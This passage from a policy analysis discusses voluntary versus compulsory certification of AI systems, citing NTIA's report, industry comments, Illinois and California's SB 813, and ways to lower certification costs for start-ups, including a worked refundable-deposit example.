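In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says it thinks voluntary certification could help people navigate the AI market and encourage developers to compete on trustworthiness, provided that the certifiers are rigorous and independent. Compulsory certification before release amounts to licensing, and NTIA considers it impractical to impose on every AI system. It reports that some commenters strongly supported compulsory certification for the riskiest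 foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses).

OpenAI, one of the supporters, favoured licences for future models likely to be more capable than those already known to be safe. The Center for AI Safety wanted powerful systems to pass checks on information security, safety culture and technical safety before release. Supporters want checks done in advance because the harm could be catastrophic, and checking afterwards would be too late.

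Engine, which represents start-ups, objected that compulsory licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around large companies. Generally Intelligent, a small AI company, argued that other policies could achieve the same goals with less harm to new entrants. Another commenter pointed out that developers might have to wait for permission even to correct errors in products already in use. NTIA concludes that governments have to weigh the benefits of proof in advance against the need to keep the market open.

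OpenAI's support for licensing doesn't show that it wanted to keep out competitors, because a company that sincerely feared its future models would have said the same. Large companies also have an ordinary commercial reason to prefer a single set of rules. CNHI reports that industry lobbyists urged Illinois lawmakers to help create a "de facto" national standard. But technology trade associations opposed the June draft of California's SB 813, so established companies don't favour every form of certification.

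The Illinois law partly addresses the objection by requiring audits only from developers with revenues above $500 million. But small developers have no audit report to show, so the exemption may not help them much if large customers get used to asking for one. Customer demand can also make a voluntary certificate compulsory in practice.

The lack of any certificate protects incumbents too. Buyers who can't tell good newcomers from bad ones will often choose a company they know. In the lemons example, a certificate allowed a sound but unknown developer to charge enough to stay in business. So certification's effect on competition depends on whether a certificate costs a newcomer less than the business it brings in.

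### Cheaper and staged certificates

Certifying less is one way to reduce the cost. A start-up whose model reads contracts could ask a certifier to check only how the company stores and deletes customers' files, and leave customers to test the model's accuracy. The certifier would have to describe these limits clearly, or customers might read too much into the certificate, as they did with TRUSTe's seal.

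A newcomer could also begin with a basic check and pay for a deeper one after finding some customers. The June draft of SB 813 would have allowed something similar, with a minimum standard for compliance with the law and an advanced standard for systems that went substantially beyond it. The legislature dropped both standards from the final version. The law still calls for the state to accept existing audits with largely the same scope, where practicable, so that companies don't have to pay twice.

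Certification fees could depend on an applicant's revenue, with large companies or public funds covering the rest of the cost. Partnership on AI asks funders to support independent assurers, especially non-profits and those working in the public interest. Low fees alone would attract more developers, both sound and unsound, so certifiers would still need to test applicants strictly.

A refundable deposit would discourage mainly the unsound ones. Return to the contract-reading service, and suppose that every applicant pays £35,000 and gets it back only if it passes. If buyers expect only sound developers to apply, they will pay £100,000 for a certified service. An unsound developer has a 30% chance of gaining £80,000 and a 70% chance of losing its deposit:

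0.3 × £80,000 − 0.7 × £35,000 = −£500

It does better by not applying. A sound developer has a 95% chance of gaining £10,000 and a 5% chance of losing its deposit:

0.95 × £10,000 − 0.05 × £35,000 = £7,750

The deposit scheme works only if developers know whether they are sound and the certifier rarely fails a sound one. A start-up would also have to find £35,000 in advance. The certifier shouldn't keep the deposits itself, because it would profit from failing developers, and SB 813 forbids designated organisations from accepting payments that depend on the outcome. A third party could hold the money instead.

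A certifier could inspect an anonymous developer. The provider of Crouton Alpha might let a certifier examine how it stores prompts and publish the findings without naming the provider. The firm with the supplier contracts would then have evidence about the provider's conduct that it could not get from a trial or another customer. If the contracts leaked anyway, the firm would need to know whom to sue, so the certifier would have to agree in advance to reveal the provider's name or pay for the damage itself. Certifiers may not agree to such terms. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings.
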